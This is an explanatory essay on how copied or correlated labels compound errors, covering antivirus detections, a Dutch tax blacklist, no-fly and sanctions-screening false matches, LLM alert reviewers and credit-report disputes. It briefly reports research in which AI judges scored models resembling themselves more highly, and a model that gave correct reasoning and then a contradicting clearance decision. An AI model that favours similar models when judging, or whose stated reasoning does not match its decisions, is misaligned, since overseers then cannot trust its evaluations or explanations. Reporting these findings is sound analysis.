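Each analyst in a cascade can be reasoning correctly. A careful analyst knows that decisions from the third onward add no information, so they put the probability of fraud at 84% whether two colleagues have said "fraud" or ten. Circular confirmation adds the further error of treating copied verdicts as independent, which would lead an analyst who saw ten "fraud" verdicts to put the probability at 99.98%.

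Engineers who build sensor networks call their version of the problem "data incest". Suppose a radar station locates a ship with a typical error of 10 metres and sends its estimate to two other stations. One of them can't detect the ship and forwards the estimate to the other, which now has two copies of it. If that station averages them as independent measurements, it calculates an error of 10/√2, or about 7 metres, though the real error is still 10. If the network recirculates the estimate until the station has counted it 100 times, the calculated error falls to 1 metre. The station may then give too little weight to new readings that show the ship is somewhere else.

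### Antivirus companies

Antivirus companies have tested for copying by planting false labels. They see one another's verdicts mainly through VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus products, or engines. *On the way to better testing*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes two tests. In the first, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it falsely, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it. The magazine's results came out at a conference in October 2009.

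Kaspersky then repeated the test with 20 harmless files, adding a false detection for ten of them and uploading all 20 several times. Ten days later, other companies were flagging all of the falsely detected files, and up to 14 companies flagged the same one. Kaspersky presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later mixed up the two tests and attributed the ten files to the magazine.

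Kaspersky's experiment was close to the one needed to measure R, which is how much setting one label raises the chance of another. Kaspersky flagged ten harmless files but not ten others. Its account gives no results for the second ten, so readers can't subtract the flags that would have appeared anyway. Kaspersky thought some of the flags came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious files.

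ESET, a competitor whose engine had flagged none of the files, also objected in *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two. It added that at least two products later flagged a harmless "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as Kaspersky's files. ESET suggested that a company might have written a rule against that compiler because of the false detections. If so, the error had spread to a file that Kaspersky never labelled, much as Petrie's flag could affect other dealers once a model had trained on it.

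The two companies soon settled most of their differences. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each agreed that false positives can spread from one company to another and can bias product tests. Kaspersky blamed those tests for much of the copying. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files can't check each one, so they decide whether a file is malicious partly by how many engines flag it. A company that correctly judges a file harmless loses marks if its competitors have flagged it. ESET mentions a test that treated a file as malicious if four or more engines detected it.

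Copying also makes sabotage possible. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that in 2012 someone uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false positives at several companies, including Kaspersky. Former Kaspersky employees told Reuters that the company had itself tried to trick competitors into flagging good files, which Kaspersky denied.

For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files daily for more than a year and compared the verdicts of 65 engines. Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose labels changed in very similar ways. In the largest group, which had six engines, any two gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files. Some of these groups have a simple explanation, such as ZoneAlarm using Kaspersky's engine, or AVG and Avast belonging to one company.

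Researchers often decide whether a file is malicious by counting how many engines flag it. The group of six could satisfy a rule requiring five detections on its own. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating engines in such groups as "redundant votes" and giving each less weight.

The study also found that some engines often changed a verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. Engines also showed a weak tendency to move toward a verdict that another engine had held for at least a week, and this tendency was stronger for "malicious" than for "harmless". These patterns don't prove that the engines copy each other directly, since two engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

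### The Dutch tax authority's blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a register of fraud signals called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*). It held more than 540,000 signals about more than 270,000 people, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision by the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to fine the finance minister over the register. Some of those people had committed fraud, but others were only suspected of it. When investigators cleared someone, they often didn't record the result in FSV, so the suspicion remained there.

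Officials consulted these FSV entries when assessing tax returns and benefit applications and when building risk models. They also automatically refused some requests for payment plans or debt settlements because of an entry. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of government answers to the Dutch parliament, says that two of the three departments involved entered incoming signals without checking their substance. Some debt-collection staff nevertheless took an entry as proof of fraud. Under one work instruction, they had to refuse a debt settlement if FSV contained a fraud report and the debt was above €10,000.

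According to the same answers, staff also used FSV to track information requests from other agencies, which the tax authority had a legal duty to answer. If a municipality asked about a resident, an official could create a fraud entry for that resident. Staff often noted in the subject line of their reply that the request was now in FSV, and auditors found 262 such emails. A municipality that took this note as a warning would have mistaken a record of its own request for evidence from the tax authority.

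PwC's *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (2022) examined 18 of the tax authority's mailboxes and found 536 cases in which staff had shared FSV information with outsiders, involving about 12,000 people. Most of those people were on lists attached to four emails, three of which went to consultancies. About 90% of the cases involved public bodies, but the private recipients included housing associations and insurers. PwC concluded that the real extent of the sharing was much greater. The regulator also found that staff regularly exported entries to separate files that colleagues without access to FSV could search, and that the tax authority couldn't see what happened to the exported data.

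It's not clear how much harm the outside sharing did. Answering parliament in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Omtzigt and Van Rij, 2023), Van Rij, the state secretary responsible, confirmed an earlier statement that the recipients' inquiries had found no consequences for individuals. But those organisations were investigating their own conduct. The harm inside the tax authority is much better documented. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) attributes €750,000 of the €3.7 million in fines to incorrect and outdated information.

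### A wrongly completed form

Judge William Alsup's 2014 findings in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* describe how a mistake on a form put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the US no-fly list. In November 2004, an FBI agent filled in a watchlist form that asked him to mark the lists she should not be on, but he misread the instruction as asking for the opposite. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. She flew out the next day, and the State Department revoked her visa before the end of the month. The agent learned of his mistake in 2013, when lawyers questioned him for the trial.

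Many agencies could act on an entry without seeing the evidence for it. A central terrorist screening database supplied names to airport security, border officers, consulates, police, and the Canadian and Australian governments. In an email that Alsup quotes, a visa official described a stack of pending revocations based on entries in an FBI watchlist file, with almost no adverse information to support them. The official saw no practical way to learn why the FBI was investigating each person without contacting every agent, and proposed treating the opening of an investigation as sufficient grounds for revocation.

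A consular officer who later saw both a watchlist entry and a revoked visa could think two departments had made separate findings, even if the second had relied on the first. Alsup compared such an entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away" and ordered the government to trace and correct the error.

The form doesn't explain everything that happened to Ibrahim. The FBI had an investigation open, and the government kept some of its later reasons secret. In 2009 it put her back in the central database under a secret exception to its usual standard of reasonable suspicion. At trial, however, it conceded that she was not a threat to national security.

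### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can agree on a wrong answer without seeing one another's labels. Zhu and colleagues disguised 80 copies of two harmless programs with tools that software companies use to protect their code. VirusTotal had never scanned these files, so its engines had no earlier verdicts to copy. About three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%.

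The false positive rates were similar on the first and last days of the test, which is further evidence against copying. Many engines apparently treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware. With the disguised files included, a rule for flagging files had to require agreement from about 45 engines for at least 95% of the flagged files to be malicious, and that rule still missed about half of the malware.

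Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that it can make everyone worse off even if the shared model is more accurate than the method each used before. In their hiring example, a firm may gain by switching to the better algorithm while the others keep their own methods. Once all the firms switch, they rank the applicants identically and lose the benefit of separate judgments, so the average quality of their hires can fall.

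The main danger for applicants is that every firm will refuse the same people. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, only one good borrower in 1,000 is refused by all three. If they all use the same model, one in ten is, although no lender's error rate has changed. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measure this effect by dividing the share of people whom every firm fails by the share expected if errors were independent. In the lender example, the ratio is 100. In their experiments, sharing training data consistently raised the ratio, while building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects.

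Language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

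A platform that has three language models vote on whether a post breaks its rules gets less than three independent opinions if the models' errors are correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, averaging the three scores reduces random error only as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent scores would.

Shared ancestry is one likely cause. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the data sets, models and tests behind 15 families of AI models and records 2,778 dependencies, some up to nine steps removed from the finished model. In one case, developers accidentally trained the initial version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had generated, and the new model repeated them. The maps show where errors could pass from one model to another, but they don't measure how many do.

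### Sharing lists without counting copies

Sharing labels has advantages, especially speed. At Stripe, disputes over stolen cards can take two months to arrive, and a thief can open accounts at several other firms in that time. According to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, sharing data helped antivirus companies identify new viruses faster. Kaspersky also defended looking at competitors' verdicts, on the grounds that if ten companies think a file is a particular kind of malware, its analysts know where to start.

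A shared flag is useful for this even when it is weak evidence. Among 100,000 accounts with the rates used above, 100 are fraudulent, and one firm's model flags 80 of those along with 3,996 honest ones. Investigators who checked only the flagged accounts would look at about 4% of the total and find 80% of the fraud. But a firm that refused everyone flagged would turn away about 50 honest customers for every fraudster. ESET thought a short-term "suspicious" flag might be defensible while a company checked the file.

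To use shared labels as evidence, a firm needs to know where they came from. A provenance record lists who or what issued a label, on what evidence, when, and who received it. With such records for Petrie's three flags, the fourth firm could trace the second and third back to the first and count one judgment, giving a probability of 2%. If the third firm had instead done its own investigation, the fourth would have two independent judgments, and the odds would be 400 to 999, or about 29%. The record should also include whether the investigator had seen the earlier flag, since that could influence the result. It would be safer for firms to record their own verdicts before looking at the shared list.

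Without these records, the fourth firm has to discount for copying it can't see. In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann published covariance intersection, a method for sensor networks that combines estimates without assuming they are independent. For flags, this means averaging their strength (the logarithms of their multipliers) instead of adding it up. Three flags that each multiply the odds by 20 then count as one such flag, so copies can't make the case look stronger. But the rule also gives a 2% probability of fraud when three firms have investigated separately and the right answer is 89%. A firm that used it would miss some fraud that provenance records would have let it recognise.

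Provenance records can't fully solve the problem of models making the same mistakes. Two firms may truthfully report separate investigations without knowing that their suppliers trained on the same faulty data. Even a complete record of that shared data wouldn't show how often the models fail together. To estimate that, the firms need to run their models on the same anchor data (cases settled without any model) and count how often both flag an innocent account. If each flags 4% of innocent accounts and both flag 3%, the second flags 75% of the innocent accounts that the first flags. The second flag can therefore multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1/0.75, or about 1.3, even if the second model catches every guilty account that the first does.

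## Sanctions screening and its false matches

Rahinah Ibrahim's troubles began with a wrong entry on a government list. Sanctions screening can label an innocent person a terrorist even when the list is correct, because a program can match them to somebody else's entry. The main US list, from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), names terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. Banks check their customers against lists like this one, and credit bureaus sell such checks to lenders, landlords and car dealers.

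### From a name to an alert

An entry on a sanctions list has a name, often some aliases and usually a date of birth. Searching for the exact name would miss many listed people, because firms' records contain typing errors, leave out middle names and spell Arabic or Russian names in different ways. Many screening programs therefore use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the letters that must change to turn one name into the other. "Cortez" becomes "Cortes" with one change in six letters, so the similarity is 5/6, or about 83 out of 100.

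Every pair of names that scores above the firm's threshold produces an alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes how a bank reviews these alerts. A level-1 analyst compares the customer's details with the list entry. The analyst clears the alert if the dates of birth clearly conflict or if the name is a different name, not another spelling, and otherwise escalates it to a level-2 investigator. Banks call the recorded result a disposition.

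### Why nearly all alerts are false

Suppose a bank has a million customers, 20 of whom are on the sanctions list. Its program raises an alert for all 20 and for 1% of everyone else, which adds about 10,000 false alerts. Only 20 of the 10,020 alerts, or one in 501, are right. If the bank cut its false alert rate to 0.1%, it would get about 1,020 alerts, and 98% of them would still be wrong because so few customers are on the list.

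Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, writes that real alerts are almost all false positives but gives no figure. In *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in California, Murguia (2020) writes that the credit bureau TransUnion reduced its false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5% after losing a lawsuit in 2010. If the rate is the share of screened people who were wrongly flagged, it fell from 50,000 per million to 5,000. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches had ever been correct.

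Firms tolerate this because a missed match can cost them far more than a false alert. According to *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (McKee, 2010), the appeals court opinion in the earlier lawsuit, civil penalties for dealing with people on the list ran up to $1 million or twice the value of the transaction at the time. Deliberate violations could bring fines of $10 million and decades in prison.

Suppose missing a listed person costs a bank $1 million on average and reviewing an alert costs $20. The bank should then review any alert with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right, and the alerts in the example have about 100 times that chance. It should even lower its threshold if doing so catches one more listed person for every 10,000 extra alerts, since it would spend $200,000 to avoid losing $1 million. The calculation leaves out the harm a false alert does to the customer, because the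 bank doesn't bear it.

### Sandra Cortez

TransUnion began adding OFAC alerts to its credit reports in 2002. When a subscribing lender ordered a report, TransUnion sent the consumer's name to a software vendor, Accuity, which compared it with the OFAC list. TransUnion often had the consumer's date of birth but did not send it. If the names were similar, TransUnion printed an alert on the report without checking further. Murguia notes that the OFAC alerts were the only information in the reports that TransUnion matched by name alone. For tax liens and bankruptcies, it used at least one other identifier.

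In March 2005 Sandra Cortez, who was born in Chicago in 1944 and had an excellent credit score, tried to buy a car in Colorado. The dealer's copy of her credit report carried OFAC alerts for a "Cortes Quintero, Sandra". The finance manager, who had never seen an OFAC alert, looked up the Treasury's list, asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. She spent six and a half hours at the dealership before she got the car.

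Cortez contacted TransUnion four times. The company told her that her report had no alerts, then that it couldn't tell what she was asking for, then again that there were no alerts. The version TransUnion gave to consumers did leave out the alerts, but they still appeared in the dealer's new copy in June 2005 and in one a landlord ordered a year later. TransUnion's policy was never to reinvestigate OFAC alerts and to refer complaints to the Treasury, while the Treasury advised consumers to complain to the credit bureau.

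TransUnion also left subscribers to check the match. Its contract said they could not refuse a customer solely because of an alert and were responsible for whatever the law required them to do about it. OFAC likewise advised anyone who received an alert to compare the details and disregard the alert if they didn't fit. But OFAC also asked credit bureaus to describe an alert as a similarity and to report a match only after verifying it, whereas TransUnion's alerts stated that the name "matches".

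A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for the harm and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. TransUnion argued that the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on the accuracy of credit reports, did not cover the alerts. The appeals court rejected that argument in August 2010 and upheld the reduced award. It found that the jury could fault TransUnion for not taking steps such as comparing birth dates.

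### Sergio Ramirez

That October, OFAC officials wrote to TransUnion that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers. TransUnion began requiring first and last names to match exactly, and in November it changed the wording of its alerts to "potential match", but it still didn't compare dates of birth.

On February 27, 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. The couple chose a car and agreed on a price, and the dealer ordered their credit reports. Ramirez's report still had the old wording, that his name matched one in the OFAC database. A salesman told him that Nissan wouldn't sell him the car because he was on a terrorist list, and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

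The report itself contained enough information to clear him. It gave his middle initial as L and his year of birth as 1976. The two listed men were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. OFAC had published the dates and TransUnion had printed them, but Accuity's software had not used them and the salesman refused to check further.

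Ramirez called the Treasury, which sent him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him there was no alert. The company then mailed him a credit report that omitted the alert and, a day later, a separate letter about a potential match, with no instructions for disputing it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on a lawyer's advice.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters between January and July 2011. In 2017 a jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or $60 million in all, and the appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent potential lenders credit reports on only 1,853 of the 8,185 during those seven months.

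In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the inaccurate alerts. Federal courts can award damages only for a concrete harm, and the majority compared a false alert to defamation, which requires telling somebody else. A false alert that stayed in TransUnion's files had not yet caused such harm. The risk that the company might send it out later could support a request for a court order to prevent this, but not a claim for damages. The federal government had argued instead that the whole class had faced a material risk of harm, according to CFPB's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a summary by the US consumer finance regulator.

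The ruling makes it hard to sue for damages over a false label before it spreads. The case then settled for $9 million. The other 6,332 people could receive a share of the money if they showed that TransUnion had sent their alert to someone during the seven months. Of these, 305 filed claims and 147 qualified, according to *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement.

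Even when a false alert has been sent out, the person wrongly flagged may not have standing to sue. Foley & Lardner's *Fourth Circuit Holds No Article III Standing* describes a 2024 decision against a tenant whose prospective landlord had received a false alert. The tenant lacked standing because the landlord hadn't read or considered it.

Another credit-reporting company was also accused of this. Midpage's *Fernandez v. CoreLogic Credco, LLC* (2024) summarizes its $58.5 million settlement, in which the roughly 705,000 members of the class for inaccurate OFAC reports were due about $47 each. Murguia writes that TransUnion further improved its software in 2013, but the National Law Review reports an August 2020 lawsuit alleging that TransUnion still matched on first and last names alone.

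### Where a loop could form

Cortez's alert probably wasn't a self-reinforcing label, even though it kept returning for more than a year. Accuity's software compared her name with the list again for each report, and her name hadn't changed. Withholding the alert in March 2005 would not have made an alert in June any less likely, so R was about zero. Deleting such an alert doesn't help, because the matcher will produce it again.

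A loop can form only if the first alert affects the next one. A bank could let that happen in several ways, but there is little evidence that banks do, and most of what follows is inference.

Errors in sanctions screening would most likely reinforce themselves through a model trained on analysts' past decisions. Huyut cites earlier work in which machine learning removed many false alerts, and a name-screening system that updates its rules with human guidance while it runs. Suppose a bank trains a model on the 10,020 alerts in the example, after its analysts wrongly cleared two of the 20 listed customers because of Turkish spellings of their Arabic names. The model learns to treat such spellings as different names. It clears the next listed customer who has one, and that clearance joins the next training set. Checking the model against the analysts' decisions would hardly help, since a model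 that cleared every alert would match those decisions 99.8% of the time. This is also a selective-labels problem, because nobody investigates customers after they are cleared.

A model can learn to flag innocent customers in the same way. If level-1 analysts tend to escalate people with a particular surname, a model trained to predict escalation will tend to flag them too, even if level-2 investigators cleared every one of them. Training the model on the final decision in each case would avoid this mistake.

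Suspicious activity reports would make even worse training labels, since a bank may never learn whether a customer it reported did anything wrong. If the bank treated every report as a confirmed case, its model would flag more customers like the ones it already suspected, and investigators would file more reports on them, much as police record more crime where they patrol more. Huyut also cites work on using language models to draft the reports' narratives, so a model could help write the training data for a later one, though this has not been documented.

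A bank that screens everyone again whenever a list changes will also get repeated alerts for the same namesake. With 12 changes a year, and analysts who correctly clear the customer 98% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong escalation in a year is

1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215, or about 22%.

These reviews are independent, so the error repeats without reinforcing itself. It would start to reinforce itself if the bank treated a history of alerts as a risk factor, because the 12 alerts all come from the same name match.

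Banks can avoid the repeated work with a "good guy" list, which suppresses alerts for customers whom a reviewer has already cleared. This spares innocent namesakes repeated checks but also locks in false clearances. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 2% of people who are on a sanctions list. Someone wrongly cleared once would have a 2% chance of getting through the next independent review, but the good guy list raises that chance to 100% by suppressing the alert. The self-reinforcing label here is "cleared", and its R is 0.98.

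By the time Cortez's case came to trial, TransUnion had similarly blocked OFAC alerts for anyone named Sandra Cortez. That rule also used the name alone, so it would have blocked alerts for a Sandra Cortez who was on the list. It would be safer to record that a specific customer, identified by date of birth, is not the person in a specific list entry, and to review the customer again if the customer's details or the list entry change.

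### Language models as reviewers

Language models can distinguish between similar names much better than fuzzy matching does. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested this at the Federal Reserve Board. They compared each of 689 names and addresses of organizations from OFAC's lists with four alternatives: an exact copy, an unrelated one, a close variant that meant the same thing and one that didn't. For "Mellat Insurance Company", for example, "Mellat Ins. Co." should match and "Mellot Insurance Corp." should not.

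Four large language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. Smaller models from the same companies cut false positives by 80%. Raising the threshold for fuzzy matching removed false matches but lost many true ones. The language models scored most pairs near 0 or 100, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

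They also took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in seven milliseconds. Sending them only the uncertain pairs cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy.

Half of the pairs in this test were true matches, whereas almost none of the pairs a bank screens are. The test also left out personal names, and Cortez and Ramirez were both falsely matched on theirs. Even a system that compared names perfectly could not have distinguished Ramirez from another Sergio Ramirez without a date of birth.

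Huyut tested the level-1 review itself, using people's names and dates of birth, and registered the hypotheses in advance. Of the 12,200 invented customers in the test, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU sanctions lists, with their names and dates of birth altered as they might be in a Turkish bank's records. The rest were innocent. A fuzzy matcher raised the alerts, and three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, decided which ones to escalate under a written policy. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the dates of birth conflicted.

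The models passed the registered safety test only because of a mistake in the data. Huyut meant to give some listed customers small date errors that the policy tolerates, but 21 of them got dates that really did conflict. The matcher raised alerts for 20 of the 21. The rule cleared those 20, as the policy required, but the test counted them as misses. The results below exclude the 21 customers.

| Reviewer | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent people escalated per 1,000 customers |
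|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

A model passed only if the results showed that it missed at most 2 percentage points more listed people than the rule did. None of the three passed on the corrected figures. The right-hand column is useful for comparing the reviewers but not for predicting a real bank's workload, because Huyut's customers included unusually many namesakes and near-namesakes.

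The errors had different causes. DeepSeek mostly treated small differences in dates as conflicts, against the policy's instructions. Gemma often mistook a different word order or a typing error for a different name. Qwen usually described the evidence correctly and then cleared the customer anyway.

The fuzzy matcher raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, while each model wrongly cleared only 17 to 24. It missed 31% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second matching method reduced this to 26%. Reviewers can't correct these misses because they never receive an alert.

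### What fewer alerts would change

If a language model removed 92% of the false alerts at the bank with a million customers, 800 would remain alongside the 20 correct ones. That would spare 9,200 people a review, but nearly 98% of the remaining alerts would still be wrong.

The remaining errors might also last longer. An analyst who misjudges a namesake in March may get it right in April, but a model given the same details will probably give the same answer. It is therefore likely to wrongly escalate the same few people, and wrongly clear the same listed people, at every rescreening and at every bank that uses it.

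Neither study examined how people behave once a model has sorted the alerts, but there are reasons to expect complacency. In the original example, an analyst could clear all 10,020 alerts unread and be right 99.8% of the time. The model's explanations may not help much. Huyut points out that someone who read only Qwen's reasons would see a correct analysis attached to a wrong decision. A program could catch this by checking whether the decision follows from the model's assessment of the name and date.

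The opposite mistake is to believe an alert too readily, as the Nissan salesman did. Car dealers rarely see these alerts, so they have little chance to learn that most are false. If a model vets the alerts first and bank staff see only a few, they may start to believe them too. A false alert would then do more harm to the person it names.

Huyut recommends having a rule compare the dates and the model judge only the names, but didn't test that combination. Huyut also argues that people should check samples of the alerts a model clears, because listed people get through when the model clears an alert wrongly. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 will require "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, and will let customers challenge those decisions. If clearing an alert counts as such a decision, using a model to send fewer alerts to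 people reduces human involvement where the regulation will require it.

Random samples would find very few of these mistakes, however. Suppose the model clears 9,200 false alerts and has a 2% chance of clearing each of the 20 correct alerts. On average it wrongly clears 0.4 listed people, and a random sample of 500 cleared alerts has only about a 2% chance of including a listed person. The bank would learn much more by adding test customers like Huyut's to its own system, some listed people with altered spellings and others innocent namesakes. It would know the right answer for each test customer in advance, so they would serve as anchor data.

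## Credit-report disputes and how often they correct errors

The false terrorist alerts on TransUnion's credit reports came from name-matching software, but most entries come from lenders, card companies and debt collectors, which the law calls furnishers. They report how much people owe and whether they pay on time. Three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) store these records and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. A scoring model such as FICO's turns the records into a number, which lenders use, often in a model of their own, to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate.

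Models therefore don't usually create the entries that people dispute. A clerk, for example, can make somebody look like a defaulter by posting a payment to the wrong account. Models produce the score and often make the lending decision, and disputes affect those only indirectly, by changing the records the models use. The comparison is still useful because several firms hold copies of each record, many others act on it, and Americans have had a legal right to contest it for more than fifty years.

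### Filing a dispute

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, anyone can dispute the accuracy or completeness of an item in their file, free of charge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* gives the bureau 30 days to reinvestigate, or 45 if the person sends more relevant information in the meantime. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must notify the furnisher and pass on all relevant information the person sent.

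The bureau must correct or delete the item if it turns out to be wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify. It then has five business days to send the person the result in writing. Someone who loses the dispute can add a statement to the file, though the bureau may limit it to 100 words. The bureau can drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but it must give its reasons.

Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the *Consent Order* (2025), its settlement with the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The order's findings, which Equifax neither admitted nor denied, describe what happened to a typical dispute.

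A person who filed online chose from a list of descriptions that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's internal dispute codes. Staff who took disputes by phone or mail tended to use a few generic codes. Equifax then sent the furnisher an electronic form with one or two of these codes, any documents the person had supplied and sometimes a line of text, which could be "cryptic or garbled". The furnisher replied with a two-digit code meaning the entry was accurate or Equifax should change or delete it. The form had no space for the furnisher to explain what it had checked. Equifax's computers applied the answer, usually without human review.

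Sending documents with a dispute often made no difference. Equifax generally accepted a document as proof only if it showed the person's name, address and full account number, and sometimes the creditor's letterhead. It didn't publish these criteria, and its staff never looked at most of the documents that people submitted online. Until February 2023, it sent bankruptcy disputes to an outside vendor without the person's documents, and its policies didn't include looking up the case in the federal courts' inexpensive database.

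The results could also be hard to understand. Some letters said both that Equifax had verified an item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. About 250,000 people received letters saying an investigation was still under way when it had finished.

### What "verified" is worth

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit reports that belonged to her ex-husband. ProPublica (2026) reports that her score fell by about 85 points, which kept her from getting the more accessible home she wanted for herself and her disabled father. She disputed the loan twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt was hers.

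In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible for the loan. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion did not comment on her case, but said it can't change a furnisher's information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

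It makes sense to ask the furnisher because it has the contract and the payment history, which the bureau doesn't, and it can easily spot an error introduced when the data was sent to the bureau. But if the furnisher's own database is wrong, an employee who compares the disputed entry with that database will find that they match.

Suppose that half of all disputed entries are wrong, and that furnishers confirm 98% of the correct entries but also 80% of the wrong ones, because their own records contain the same mistakes. A confirmation would then be only about 1.2 times as likely for a correct entry as for a wrong one, so it would raise the probability that the entry is correct from 50% to 55%. If furnishers checked the signed contract and the bank records, and so confirmed only 10% of the wrong entries, a confirmation would raise the probability to 91%, although the bureau would receive the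 same two-digit code.

If all three bureaus asked the same loan company about Sheppard, the answers they received came from one database, and counting them as independent evidence would be circular confirmation.

A wrong "verified" result can also be self-reinforcing in the strict sense, because it can make the error harder to dispute again. Equifax's policy was to presume that a third dispute about the same item within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. A person whose first two disputes failed because the furnisher's database was wrong would find it harder to get a third investigation. The CFPB found that Equifax had no adequate way to tell whether someone was repeating a bad argument or the earlier investigations had failed.

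### Deleted entries that come back

Deleting an entry from the bureau's file doesn't necessarily delete it from the furnisher's database, so the furnisher may send it again. The law allows the bureau to put the entry back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau then has five business days to tell the person in writing that the entry is back, name the furnisher and explain the person's right to add a statement to the file. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted entries from reappearing by accident.

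Those procedures work only if the credit bureau recognises a deleted entry when it returns. Equifax usually kept a hidden record of a deleted item so that it could block new copies. Sometimes, though, it erased the item completely and had nothing to compare a new copy with. Even when it kept the record, it generally blocked a new copy only if certain fields matched almost exactly. If a creditor sold the debt to a collection company, the same false debt could return to the report under a new name.

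Equifax also had no dispute code for an entry that had reappeared after a successful dispute. It handled such a complaint as a new dispute and didn't tell the furnisher that the person had already won.

Corrections spread much less readily than errors. The bureau tells past recipients of the report about a correction only if the person asks it to and names them, and it has to tell only those who received the report within the last six months, or two years if they wanted it for employment. A lender that refused someone because of a false debt may never learn that the bureau deleted it. The law does require the national bureaus to run an automated system through which a furnisher can report an error to all of them, but this doesn't help if the furnisher keeps confirming that the false information is correct.

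### When the records are right and the score is wrong

On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed code on the server that calculated scores. Until April 8, certain calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one. A scoring model could therefore receive wrong information about, for example, a person's history of late credit-card payments, even though every entry in the person's file was correct.

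Equifax concluded that the error had lowered more than 600,000 people's scores by at least 10 points, including 139,000 people whose scores fell by 25 or more. It also sold some of the faulty calculations to other companies, whose models may have used them to produce wrong scores. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action.

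Disputes were a poor way to find this upstream error, because a person who checked their report entry by entry would have found nothing to dispute. Equifax could detect the error by running the old and new code on the same files and comparing the scores.

A second coding error that month affected people because they had filed disputes. It duplicated some of the collection debts they were contesting, and the duplicates appeared in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code in April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

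None of these figures measures the share of credit reports that contain an error. The Federal Trade Commission's 2012 accuracy study and its follow-up predate all of these events, so they can't show how accurate reports are today. Measuring current accuracy would take a random sample of people, because those who file disputes have more reason than most to think their reports are wrong.

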